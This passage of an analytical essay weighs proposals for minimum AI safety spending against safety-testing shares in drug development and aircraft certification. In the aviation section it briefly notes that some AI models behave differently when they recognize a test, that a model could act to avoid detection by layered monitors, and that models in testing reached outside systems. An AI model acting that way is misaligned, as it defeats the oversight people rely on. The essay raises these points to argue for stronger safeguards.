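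A minimum for risk mitigation would not necessarily be a minimum for research. Unless the rules defined risk mitigation narrowly, a lab might meet the requirement by running more filters and monitors, which are safeguard operations rather than research. A monitoring system like OpenAI's, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, could meet much of the requirement without producing any new knowledge.

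US senators have discussed a different approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A company could meet this duty while spending little, or spend billions and still fail to meet it. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), which might include a Californian minimum.

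### What a fixed share does well

People can agree on a fixed share without agreeing about the danger. A cost-benefit calculation needs a probability of disaster, and AI researchers' estimates differ enormously. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and someone who thinks it is 40% can both sign a statement asking for one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety. But VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Yann LeCun thought current risks did not call for such urgent measures, and anyone who shares that view has little reason to accept a third.

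A share also grows with the industry, unlike a budget fixed in dollars or OpenAI's fixed stock of compute. A lab required to spend a third of its R&D budget on safety must triple its safety spending when it triples its R&D. And if the rule binds every lab, none loses ground to a rival by obeying it. This matters because Hinton, according to BNN Bloomberg, has little faith that companies will choose safety individually. OpenAI's pledge lacked this advantage because its rivals had promised nothing similar, and it could have used every chip that went to Superalignment to compete with them.

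Outsiders can check what share of its compute a lab uses for safety more easily than they can judge the quality of its research. Dean and Larsen propose that each lab keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording each job's chip-hours, who ran it, and which model and data it used. They think a basic version would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even for those companies. If that means six percentage points of a lab's compute, auditors could tell a lab that uses a third of its compute for safety from one that uses a tenth, but could hardly tell Anthropic's 6% from nothing. The scheme also only has to separate capability research from other uses. Enforcing a safety minimum would also require separating safety research from the rest of those other uses, such as serving customers.

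### The trouble with choosing a number

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases both numbers in its title on nuclear power. Safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and ptd takes the midpoint, 25%. The 205 is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. ptd compares the damage from the Chernobyl disaster, about $700 billion, with $3–6 billion for what may be the most damaging AI attack so far, which happened when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Getting from the AI attack to Chernobyl takes seven or eight doublings, which puts the threshold between 203 and 208.

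ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the 25% is shakier still. A reactor's capital cost includes containment buildings and backup cooling, which are known protections that somebody has to build. They say little about how much to spend on discovering protections that nobody has yet. The better idea in the post is that the share should rise with capability, since a constant third asks for the same proportion from a lab with harmless models as from one whose models could do enormous damage.

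A fixed share can be too much or too little, depending on how much the research reduces risk. One-third of the invented lab's R&D is $1.67 billion. If $40 million of research halves the remaining risk, the best budget is $300 million, and the extra $1.37 billion could prevent at most about $55 million of expected damage. If halving the remaining risk costs $1 billion, the best budget is $2.8 billion. Reaching it would cost another $1.1 billion and prevent about $1.7 billion of expected damage.

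Defenders of a fixed share can reply that the exact number hardly matters while spending is far too low. If the right share is between 15% and 50%, a lab at 6% should spend more. This is a fair argument for an increase, but it requires an independent reason to think the right share is well above 6%, and it doesn't establish how much is enough.

### Relabelling

A spending target gives a lab a reason to call more of its work safety research. The hypothetical lab could reach one-third without reassigning any researchers or chips. It could first count its $700 million of mixed work as safety, which would bring safety spending to $1 billion, or 20% of its $5 billion R&D budget. It could then classify $2 billion of training runs as part of making a product instead of R&D, which would shrink the R&D budget to $3 billion and raise safety's share to one-third.

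Bengio and colleagues' list is broad, which would make this easier. It includes robustness, meaning that a model behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations, and stopping models from producing false but convincing answers. Both are important for safety, and paying customers want both anyway.

A company can relabel capability research as safety research without acting in bad faith. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a "human-level" automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI that could study how to keep AI under control, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. An AI that could do such research well could probably do capability research too. Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it promised, some of the 20% might have made its models more capable.

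The usual remedy is a strict definition, backed by audits, that counts doubtful cases as capability research. This prevents labs from meeting the target by counting doubtful work as safety, but it could also discourage useful research. The invented lab would get no credit for its $700 million of mixed work and would have to find $1.37 billion of purely safety-related projects, so it might cut useful mixed research to fund them. Under the strict definition, a lower target would do less harm than a high one. Regulators could also fix the denominator by requiring labs to include all training compute in R&D. But by October 2023, Mukherjee reported, some companies had already responded to warnings about AI by objecting to high compliance costs, and rules this detailed would give them more grounds to object.

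### Spending without results

Even honest accounts show only how much a lab spent on safety, not whether the research was useful. A lab could meet the target by running huge, uninformative experiments, but if it discovered a cheap way to detect deception in its models, it would have to find something else to spend the money on. This risk is greater when the target is a share of compute, because safety research often needs fewer chips than capability research. Managers with a quota to fill would have reason to favour whichever safety project used the most compute.

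A sudden jump to one-third would also run into a shortage of people. One-third of Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of 2026 is about $3.2 billion. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time technical safety workers worldwide, so Anthropic alone would be spending more than $5 million for each of them in six months. Much of the money would have to go to compute or to researchers new to the subject. Labs could ease the shortage by moving capability researchers to safety work and raising the share over several years. Some of those researchers would probably be very good at it, but the first billion dollars would still almost certainly improve safety more than the third billion.

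In addition to minimum spending, Bengio and colleagues want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. A working safety case would make the one-third rule largely unnecessary, since a lab that could prove its models safe on 5% of its R&D budget would have no reason to spend more. But as Westover argues, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model. Until someone does, a minimum share at least pays for people to look for one, provided that the labs don't decide what counts towards that share.

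## Drug development: how much of the budget is safety testing

A regulator, not the drug company, decides which safety tests a drug must pass before it can be sold. Drug makers also seem to spend a far larger share of their R&D on testing than AI labs do. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (mxschons, 2024), written by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, puts safety and quality at 50–90% of drug R&D, compared with "low single-digit percentages" at AI companies. The one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for is below the low end of that drug R&D range.

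The 50–90% figure includes animal experiments, every clinical trial, manufacturing quality control, and the drug candidates that companies abandoned, some of which were harmless but did not work. Counting only the stages that mainly test for harm gives less than half.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company may start by screening thousands of chemicals for useful effects and for toxicity. Toxicologists then give the promising ones to animals, in single large doses and in smaller doses over a long period, and look for poisoning, organ damage and cancer. The results help set a safe starting dose for people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, usually five or fewer out of 10,000 chemicals go on to trials in people.

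Phase I is the first test in humans. Doctors give the drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to find out what dose people can tolerate and what side effects it has. In phase II they give it to patients with the disease to see whether it works and learn more about its safety. Phase III repeats this with many more patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. PhRMA, a US trade association of large drug makers, notes that phase III includes elderly people, patients who take other drugs and patients with impaired organs, who may react badly to a drug that healthy volunteers tolerate.

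The company then submits its results to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reviewers judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. After approval, the company and the regulator watch for side effects that the trials missed, and the company may run further studies, known as phase IV trials.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the typical size, cost and success rate of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018.

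| Stage | Trials | Patients per trial | Cost per candidate | Candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human tests | – | – | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase I | 2 | 51 | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase II | 2 | 235 | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase III | 3 | 630 | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | – | – | $2.6 million | 88% |
| Phase IV | 2 | 708 | $40.9 million | – |

Multiplying the success rates gives 8.5%, so a company has to start animal testing on about 12 candidates for each drug it gets approved. The whole path to approval takes nearly ten years.

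Monitoring continues after approval because even phase III trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n*. Three phase III trials with 630 patients each, half of them taking the drug, make *n* equal to 945, so they can rule out a side effect that affects more than about one patient in 315. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 9% chance of appearing in these trials, even though a popular drug may have millions of users.

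### Why estimates of the cost disagree

The best-known estimate of what a new drug costs to develop comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs. It put the average at $1.4 billion per approved drug in 2013 dollars, including spending on candidates that failed. Adding a 10.5% annual cost of capital, because investors wait years for a return, raised the estimate to $2.6 billion, and including R&D after approval raised it to $2.9 billion.

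Sertkaya and colleagues arrived at a much lower estimate. They combined the cost per patient in thousands of negotiated trial contracts with the number of patients and the chance of failure at each stage. They estimated that a successful drug costs $173 million in cash, $516 million after including failures, and $879 million after also including an 11% cost of capital (all in 2018 dollars).

The estimates of $173 million and $2.9 billion differ partly because they include different things. When both include failures and exclude the cost of capital, DiMasi and colleagues' estimate is still 2.7 times as high. Sertkaya and colleagues suggest that different success rates and trial lengths may explain part of this. The sources also differ, since DiMasi and colleagues relied on self-reported company figures that outside researchers cannot inspect. Drug makers cite high development costs to defend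 high prices, and *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (Love, 2016) describes DiMasi and his two coauthors as industry consultants. But the contract data may be too low, because they lack some early trials and trials outside the United States.

Wouters and colleagues instead used companies' public reports and estimated a mean cost of $1.3 billion per drug, including failures and the cost of capital, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*. They found usable figures for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, whose trials may be cheaper.

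The safety share depends less on the total cost than on whether that total includes failures and the cost of capital. In Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate, work before human tests is 6.8% of the cash cost of one successful drug. The share rises to 27% when they include failures, because the company pays for this early work on all 12 candidates but for phase III on only one or two. It reaches 40% with the cost of capital, because the company waits longest for a return on the money it spends first. The work itself is the same in all three calculations. Early costs are also the weakest part of the estimate, because data on them are scarce and Sertkaya and colleagues had to borrow DiMasi and colleagues' ratio of early costs to trial costs.

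### A narrow and a broad safety share

EFPIA's *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), a yearbook from the European drug makers' association, gives the latest breakdown of R&D spending by stage, covering PhRMA's members in 2024. The table shows this breakdown beside Sertkaya and colleagues' costs for one approved drug, which we split by phase using their success rates.

| Stage | Industry R&D, 2024 | One drug, cash only | One drug, with failures |
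|---|---|---|---|
| Before human tests | 15.0% | 6.8% | 27.0% |
| Phase I | 7.0% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Phase II | 10.2% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| Phase III | 27.4% | 51.7% | 29.9% |
| Review | 2.7% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| After approval | 7.7% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Not classified | 30.0% | – | – |
| Narrow share | 29.7% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Broad share | 67.3% | 98.5% | 95.4% |

The narrow estimate of safety testing's share of the budget includes work before human trials, phase I trials, and R&D after approval. The broad estimate also includes phase II and III trials. Neither estimate includes regulatory review.

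Even the narrow share includes work that has little to do with harm. PhRMA (2022) defines the stage before human tests as everything from synthesizing a compound to first giving it to a person, so it includes checking whether the compound does anything useful. R&D after approval can include a trial to show that the drug treats a second disease. Without the pre-human stage, the narrow share for 2024 would be 14.7%. The narrow share could also be too low, because some of the unclassified 30% must have paid for toxicology and phase I trials.

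The unclassified money also makes trends hard to read, because it grew from 18% to 30% of the total over three years. That growth makes safety spending look as if it fell sharply from 2021, when the same method gives a narrow share of 37% and a broad share of 77%. As a share of the money that companies did classify, the narrow count hardly changed, going from 45% to 42%. PhRMA's members are also mostly large companies. They spent $102 billion on R&D in 2021, while Janssen's *Study shows 2021 global pharmaceutical R&D investment reached $276B* cites a worldwide estimate almost three times as high.

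The weakness of the broad share is that it covers 96% of the R&D that companies classified in 2024, so it barely separates safety work from other R&D. The industry itself has described safety work this broadly. PhRMA's *Industry Profile 1999* (1999) attributes the length of drug development largely to careful safety assessment, which it says runs from animal tests to monitoring after approval.

Companies cannot easily split the cost of phases II and III between safety and efficacy because the same trials test both. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, a nurse measures blood pressure and asks about dizziness at the same visit, and the company pays for one visit. Assigning half of the cost of phases II and III to safety would give a safety share of 48.5% for 2024, but there is no basis in the data for choosing a half over a fifth.

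A rough way to identify safety spending is to ask whether a company would still pay for the work if its drug could do no serious harm. It would skip animal toxicity tests, but it would still have to run most of phases II and III, because regulators also require proof that the drug works. By that test, the narrow share is closer to the truth, and 50–90% is too high for safety alone.

### No sale without proof

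Drug makers took on these budgets because regulators required testing. *Pharmaceutical research and development*, a critical account from the advocacy group Health Action International, says that companies used to sell very dangerous drugs without proper testing and explained, "We weren't told we had to test". Then thalidomide, a sedative that women took during pregnancy, caused many children to be born with deformed limbs. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* recounts that regulators responded by demanding animal safety studies, and that the FDA required companies to apply before they tested a new substance on people. In 1962 Congress also made companies prove that a drug works before they could sell it.

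This rule changes what a test is worth to the company that pays for it. Without it, a company would gain from a safety test only if the findings saved it more in lawsuits and lost reputation than the test cost. With it, skipping the test costs the company all of the drug's sales. Suppose phase III costs $90 million and has a 58% chance of ending in approval, and that an approved drug would earn $1 billion after its other costs. The expected gain from running the trial is

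0.58 × $1 billion − $90 million = $490 million

The company would therefore run the phase III trial even if its managers cared nothing about side effects, and its rivals cannot get to market sooner by skipping theirs.

The regulator asks for evidence and lets the company set the budget. The cost of that evidence varies widely. Including failures and the cost of capital, Sertkaya and colleagues estimate $379 million for a drug against infections and $1.76 billion for a painkiller or anaesthetic. With that much variation, an FDA rule that every company spend 30% of its R&D budget on safety would make little sense. The industry's 30% or 67% share results from the required tests, and it would change if the tests became cheaper.

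This spending is compulsory, but that doesn't show that the amount is right. Health Action International complains in the same account that a new medicine need only beat a placebo, not the medicines already on sale. Someone who thinks the FDA keeps useful drugs from patients for too long would complain instead that the requirements are too strict.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The main reasons for requiring approval before a drug is sold also apply to AI models. The public cannot tell whether either product is safe by looking at it, the seller knows more than the buyer, and millions of people may be using the product before harm is obvious. Requiring proof of safety before sale makes the company that expects to profit pay for the testing. mxschons argues that AI needs more than this, because drug trials test for accidental harm, not for how someone might use a drug as a weapon.

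A company can safely discover a drug's dangers in a trial because the harm almost always stops with the participants. They have agreed to take part, a phase I trial has only about 50 of them, and a doctor can stop giving the drug. With AI tests, there is no assurance that the harm will be contained. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, so a rule that applies only at the point of sale would have come too late. This is hardly a reason to spend less than drug makers do, but more of the money would have to go to containing models while labs train and test them.

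The statistics of drug trials also carry over badly to AI. mxschons proposes testing for misuse as a drug company tests for side effects. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with a million dollars each could get a dangerous ability out of a model, a lab would spend $3 billion paying 3,000 such groups to try. Testing one model against one kind of attacker would thus cost almost a third of Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of 2026.

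A low failure rate in safety tests would be less reassuring for an AI model than for a drug. One patient's allergic reaction doesn't make the next patient allergic, so a rate of one in 1,000 stays at one in 1,000. But if one group in 1,000 finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, the other 999 can copy it. Some models, unlike drugs, also behave differently when they recognize a test.

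Comparing shares of R&D is also misleading because drugs and models have different costs. Making enough of a new compound for a trial is fairly cheap, while each phase III patient costs about $53,000. For a frontier model, training is the expensive part. Suppose a company spends $50 million inventing a drug and $100 million testing it, and a lab spends $1 billion training a model and $100 million testing it. The same $100 million of testing is 67% of the drug company's total and 9% of the lab's. mxschons seems to allow for some of this, since the post recommends a minimum of about one dollar of testing and other assurance for every ten dollars of training, despite the 50–90% figure for drugs.

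The drug makers' figure is six times Anthropic's as a share of R&D, but about twice Anthropic's as a share of sales. PhRMA's members spent 21% of their sales on R&D in 2021, so the narrow share for that year comes to about 8% of sales. Applying Anthropic's 6% to its R&D expense gives 3.6% of revenue.

### Running tests and inventing them

All of these comparisons set drug testing beside AI safety research, which is a different activity. A toxicologist who gives a new compound to rats usually follows a protocol that the regulator already accepts. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is running an established set of tests for dangerous abilities on each new model, and as far as is publicly known, no frontier lab has said what that costs. Anthropic's 6% is for safety research, much of which goes into working out what the tests should be.

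Drug makers do some research of that kind too. *In vitro tools for orally inhaled drug products* cites a finding that animal studies in two species predict human toxicity only 71% of the time. Toxicologists are therefore developing alternatives, such as tests on cells in a dish. PhRMA's survey doesn't show how much companies spend on this work. Quality control is the only area where the survey separates developing a method from using it, counting development as R&D and excluding routine checks. If it treated safety tests the same way, most of the narrow share would disappear.

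The drug figures are therefore a poor target for an AI safety research budget. They are more useful for judging how much a lab should spend on checking a finished model, once good checks exist. Drug regulators could demand proof of safety because toxicologists and doctors already had at least rough ways to provide it, but nobody yet has such methods for very capable AI models.

An approval rule might help to pay for the missing methods. If a lab couldn't release a model without convincing evidence of safety, it would have a strong reason to fund research into how to produce that evidence. Drug makers have funded research into tests in response to their own approval rules, but they haven't always looked for the test that finds the most harm. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* describes an industry programme to replace long cancer studies in rodents with shorter ones in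 genetically engineered mice. The new test would save about $750,000 per drug, and the time saved could be worth a billion dollars in extra sales under patent. The industry toxicologist who chaired the programme's steering committee proposed making the long studies optional in most cases, even though US government scientists had found that testing in the engineered mice without long-term rat studies missed a considerable number of substances that cause cancer in people.

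## Aircraft certification: spending set by a required failure rate

Aviation is the most developed example of an outcome benchmark. Regulators set a maximum rate for dangerous failures, which is about one per billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy an airliner. The manufacturer then spends whatever it takes to show that its design meets the limit.

### Where one in a billion comes from

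British regulators set a maximum accident rate for Concorde's systems in the 1960s, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They put the rate of severe accidents at the time at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, such as controls and electrical power. So they allowed Concorde's systems to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

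Adding up every possible failure to check that total would have been impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as "all flight controls lost", whatever the cause. They gave each condition an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The assumed total of 100 failure conditions is the weakest number here. The Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, describes it as arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each occurring at exactly the maximum allowed rate, would have one severe accident per million hours from its systems alone, the same rate that airliners of the 1960s had from all causes.

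*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, the fleet would have about one accident from these failures in its lifetime. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. At the same rate, 5,000 aircraft would have about 50 accidents, which nobody would accept. The FAA has kept the limit anyway because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, and it stresses that the limit is not a target for the accident rate. Presumably most failure conditions are much rarer than the limit allows.

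### Showing that a design meets the limit

No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by flying the aircraft. To be 95% confident of that rate, a company would need about 3 billion hours without the failure, which would take a hundred aircraft 10,000 years at 3,000 hours a year each.

Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they know from years of use. Suppose three computers can each control the aircraft, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three at once, such as a fire or a shared design mistake, the aircraft loses all its computers about once in a million hours, a thousand times the calculated rate. So the FAA expects manufacturers to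 look for shared causes and not assume that backups are independent.

The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and a very low calculated probability does not normally exempt a failure from this rule. Even for combinations of failures, a low calculated probability is not enough if experience suggests that the combination can happen.

Less dangerous failures have looser limits. The table lists the FAA's limits with the aviation industry's software grades and the number of objectives Rushby reports for each grade under DO-178B, a 1992 software standard.

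| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
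| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | – |

The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Inspecting the design may be enough for a minor failure, but a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed study with calculated probabilities. A company therefore has to spend the most where a failure would do the most harm, without anyone first agreeing on a percentage to spend on safety.

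### Software has no wear rate

Pumps and wires fail at rates that engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. A bug produces the same error every time the same circumstances arise. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the company wrote and checked its software. The current standard, DO-178C, came out in 2012 and keeps the five levels, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes. The standard's objectives include tracing each requirement through to the code and the tests. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do some of the checking.

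Under DO-178B, level A has only one more objective than level B, though its failure limit is a hundred times stricter. The extra objective is a demanding form of test coverage. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the wheels are on the ground and either the speed is high or the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination when there are many conditions, because the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions, while each added condition doubles the number of combinations.

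Rushby points out a puzzle in this scheme. The limits are failure rates, but the objectives are all about whether the code is correct, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. One answer, which Rushby credits to earlier work by Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the extra checking raises the probability that the program has no dangerous flaw at all. A flawless program never fails dangerously, so

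failure rate = probability of a flaw × failure rate if there is a flaw

If engineers put the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000, and a flawed program would fail once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is one per billion hours. But the chance of a flaw is a judgement, and nobody can measure it the way they measure the life of a pump.

A program can also do what its requirements say and still be dangerous, if the requirements are wrong. For an FAA programme, Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, surveyed 300 people in the US aviation software industry. Of those asked, 28% had worked on a system that met DO-178B and later needed a service bulletin or safety directive because of a software-related error. They named 146 causes, of which 69 were in the requirements and 35 in the coding.

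### What the checking costs

The same survey is the best source on which checks are expensive and which ones companies would do anyway. Its answers are opinions rather than financial records, and they are more than 25 years old.

| Activity | Called its cost "substantial" | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |
| Tracing requirements | 55% | 66% |
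| Checking by someone other than the author | 47% | 58.5% |
| Level A coverage testing | 67.5% | 24% |

Another 7% called the cost of coverage testing nearly prohibitive. If most companies would do most of the other checks anyway, the standard raises their costs by less than the full cost of compliance, and coverage testing probably accounts for much of the increase. Of the people with level A experience, 71% said coverage testing never or rarely found errors. But 21 of the 116 who had found errors said some were critical to safety, so the testing could still be worth its cost if it occasionally prevents a crash.

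Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, directly measured the effort of coverage testing on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. Coverage testing took about 40% of all testing time and found important errors that ordinary testing against the requirements could not detect. Many of the untested parts of the code handled errors, and engineers rarely see such code in use. The study covered one small program, which was not from an airliner. Dupuy and Leveson note that aviation companies do not publish such data about their own testing.

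Estimates for whole projects mostly come from businesses that sell help with certification, and they are weak evidence.

- Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, a consultant's conference talk, puts the increase in certification costs from DO-178B at 20–40%, and adds that DO-178C can cost more still.
- IBM's *DO-178C compliance*, a page that promotes its software, has projects costing 25–40% more than they would without the standard. That would make compliance 20–29% of the new total.
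- Synopsys, which sells a tool for finding software defects, quotes $25 to $100 per line of code, and up to double that for the most critical code.
- Siemens' *Verification management*, an advertisement for an ebook, has certification taking "as much as 75%" of a programme's total cost, with no source for the figure.

The estimates differ partly because IBM's covers software projects and Siemens' covers an entire programme. For small aircraft, Abbott Aerospace's *The Follow Up To The Follow Up To The Aerial Urban Mobility*, a self-described opinion piece, found that more than 30 programmes each spent about $35–45 million a year. However, that figure combines development and certification.

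No sound industry-wide figure exists for certification or verification as a share of development cost. Better accounting would only partly fix this, because safety and design are hard to separate in an aircraft. Rushby gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. Engineers may add a system that detects and puts out fires, and then they have to study how that system could fail, which may change the design again. The airline buys the fire system as part of the aircraft, so its cost may never be recorded as safety spending. The claim that AI labs should match aviation's safety share therefore relies on a number that nobody has properly measured.

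### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An amended certificate lets the manufacturer rely on earlier approvals for unchanged parts and concentrate on showing that the changes are safe.

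One change was a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot action. It relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wings met the air. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

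Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that the House investigation faulted Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The permitted rate for a major failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic failures. If Boeing had correctly classed the activation as catastrophic, that rule would have barred a design that relied on one sensor.

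Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, which was normal practice. Seven years before the first crash, Rushby compared this practice to a "fox guarding the henhouse" but thought it defensible, because employees know their systems better than outsiders do and the FAA would otherwise need a huge staff. The record at the time supported this view, since nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. JURIST lists conflicts of interest among these employees as one of the investigation's five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

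Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes led regulators to ground the aircraft and cost Boeing "billions of dollars". Certifying 100,000 lines of critical code would cost $20 million at Synopsys's highest price of $200 a line. Even a $2 billion loss would be 100 times that amount. So Boeing failed to get MCAS right despite having a strong financial reason to do so.

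Spending more on the same checks would probably not have helped Boeing. MCAS did broadly what its requirements specified, so extra tests of the code against those requirements would have passed. The mistake was in the assumption about pilots, and correcting it required someone willing to challenge that assumption and able to delay the aircraft if Boeing disagreed. DO-178B's rule on independence would not have guaranteed such a person. A colleague with the same deadline can do the checking, because the rule requires a different person but not a different organization, as 86% of those who answered Hayhurst and colleagues' question knew.

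Money still mattered somewhat. Production pressure is partly a company's decision not to pay for more time, and a regulator needs a budget to hire enough engineers that it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's staff. The MAX is also a single design, and the same system of delegated checks had approved many safe aircraft before it. But I doubt a larger safety budget would have made the MAX safe if the same people had spent the money on the same questions.

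### Could an AI lab state a failure rate?

A lab could easily state a tolerable rate, such as one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Showing that its models meet that rate is much harder, because each number in the Concorde derivation relied on knowledge that AI developers lack. British regulators could start from an accident rate because airliners had already crashed many times. They could attribute a tenth of the accidents to aircraft systems because investigators had studied the causes. Although the hundred failure conditions were a guess, engineers could list what an aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if each function failed. Nobody has a comparable list for a very capable model, which may find ways to cause harm that its developers never considered.

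AI has the advantage of building up experience quickly. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone. If a type of failure never occurred in a billion decisions, a lab could be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about three in a billion, provided the monitors would have noticed it and later decisions resemble the earlier ones. This measurement is useful for small, frequent failures.

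If a model makes a billion decisions a month, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per decision is far too high, because it would mean about one catastrophe a month. To limit catastrophes to one in 1,000 years, the chance would have to be below one in 12 trillion. A model's track record loses much of its value when the lab releases a new model. The FAA accepts experience with an earlier system as evidence only if the new one is closely similar in design and use. New frontier models appear several times a year, whereas Rushby notes that generations of aircraft are 10 or 20 years apart.

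A failure rate calculated from separate safeguards will be too low if the safeguards tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose a lab trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a second model to monitor it, and has people review the cases the monitor flags. If each safeguard misses one attack in 1,000, all three would miss one in a billion, but only if their misses were unrelated. Two models with similar training may miss the same attacks, and reviewers never see the cases the monitor misses. Unlike a worn-out pump in an aircraft, an attacker can also search for weak points and keep trying until something gets past every safeguard. A model that acted to avoid detection could do the same.

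The FAA doesn't quantify every risk either. It considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of crew errors, and it limits its numerical method to hazards that engineers can control statistically. Some complex systems may have too many states to test exhaustively, so for those the FAA relies on a disciplined process that traces each requirement to the design and checks the result. This process is also hard to apply to an AI model, because no engineer wrote the model's behaviour line by line and nobody can identify the part that carries out a given requirement.

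A safety case would give a lab more freedom to choose its evidence. Rushby thinks safety cases suit new technology better than fixed standards, which change slowly, but warns that safety cases can be untrustworthy. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

A lab could apply several of aviation's rules without setting a failure rate. It could grade its systems by the worst harm they could do, and check an agent that can change the lab's own training code far more thoroughly than a chatbot that summarises documents. It could require more than one safeguard against any catastrophe. It could have outsiders decide the grades, so that the team that wants to release a model doesn't decide how dangerous it is. When a new system lacks enough data, the FAA asks manufacturers to build in extra caution and relax it only as they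 gain experience. A lab could do the same by giving a new model little access at first.

None of these rules yields a budget for AI safety research. Aircraft manufacturers, like drug companies, mostly apply known tests, but an AI lab would first have to invent them, and the cost of doing that can't be worked out from a required failure rate.

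## Cybersecurity: a share of IT spending and a limit from expected loss

Most companies decide for themselves how much to spend on cybersecurity. No regulator approves their defences as the FDA approves drugs, and nobody can tell them how likely the next attack is or what the attackers will try. AI labs are in a similar position, which makes cybersecurity a tempting reference class. It provides two benchmarks. In surveys, companies spend roughly 6–11% of their information technology (IT) budgets on security. Under an economic model from 2002, a company should rarely spend more on extra protection than about 37% of the loss it expects without it.

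### What companies spend

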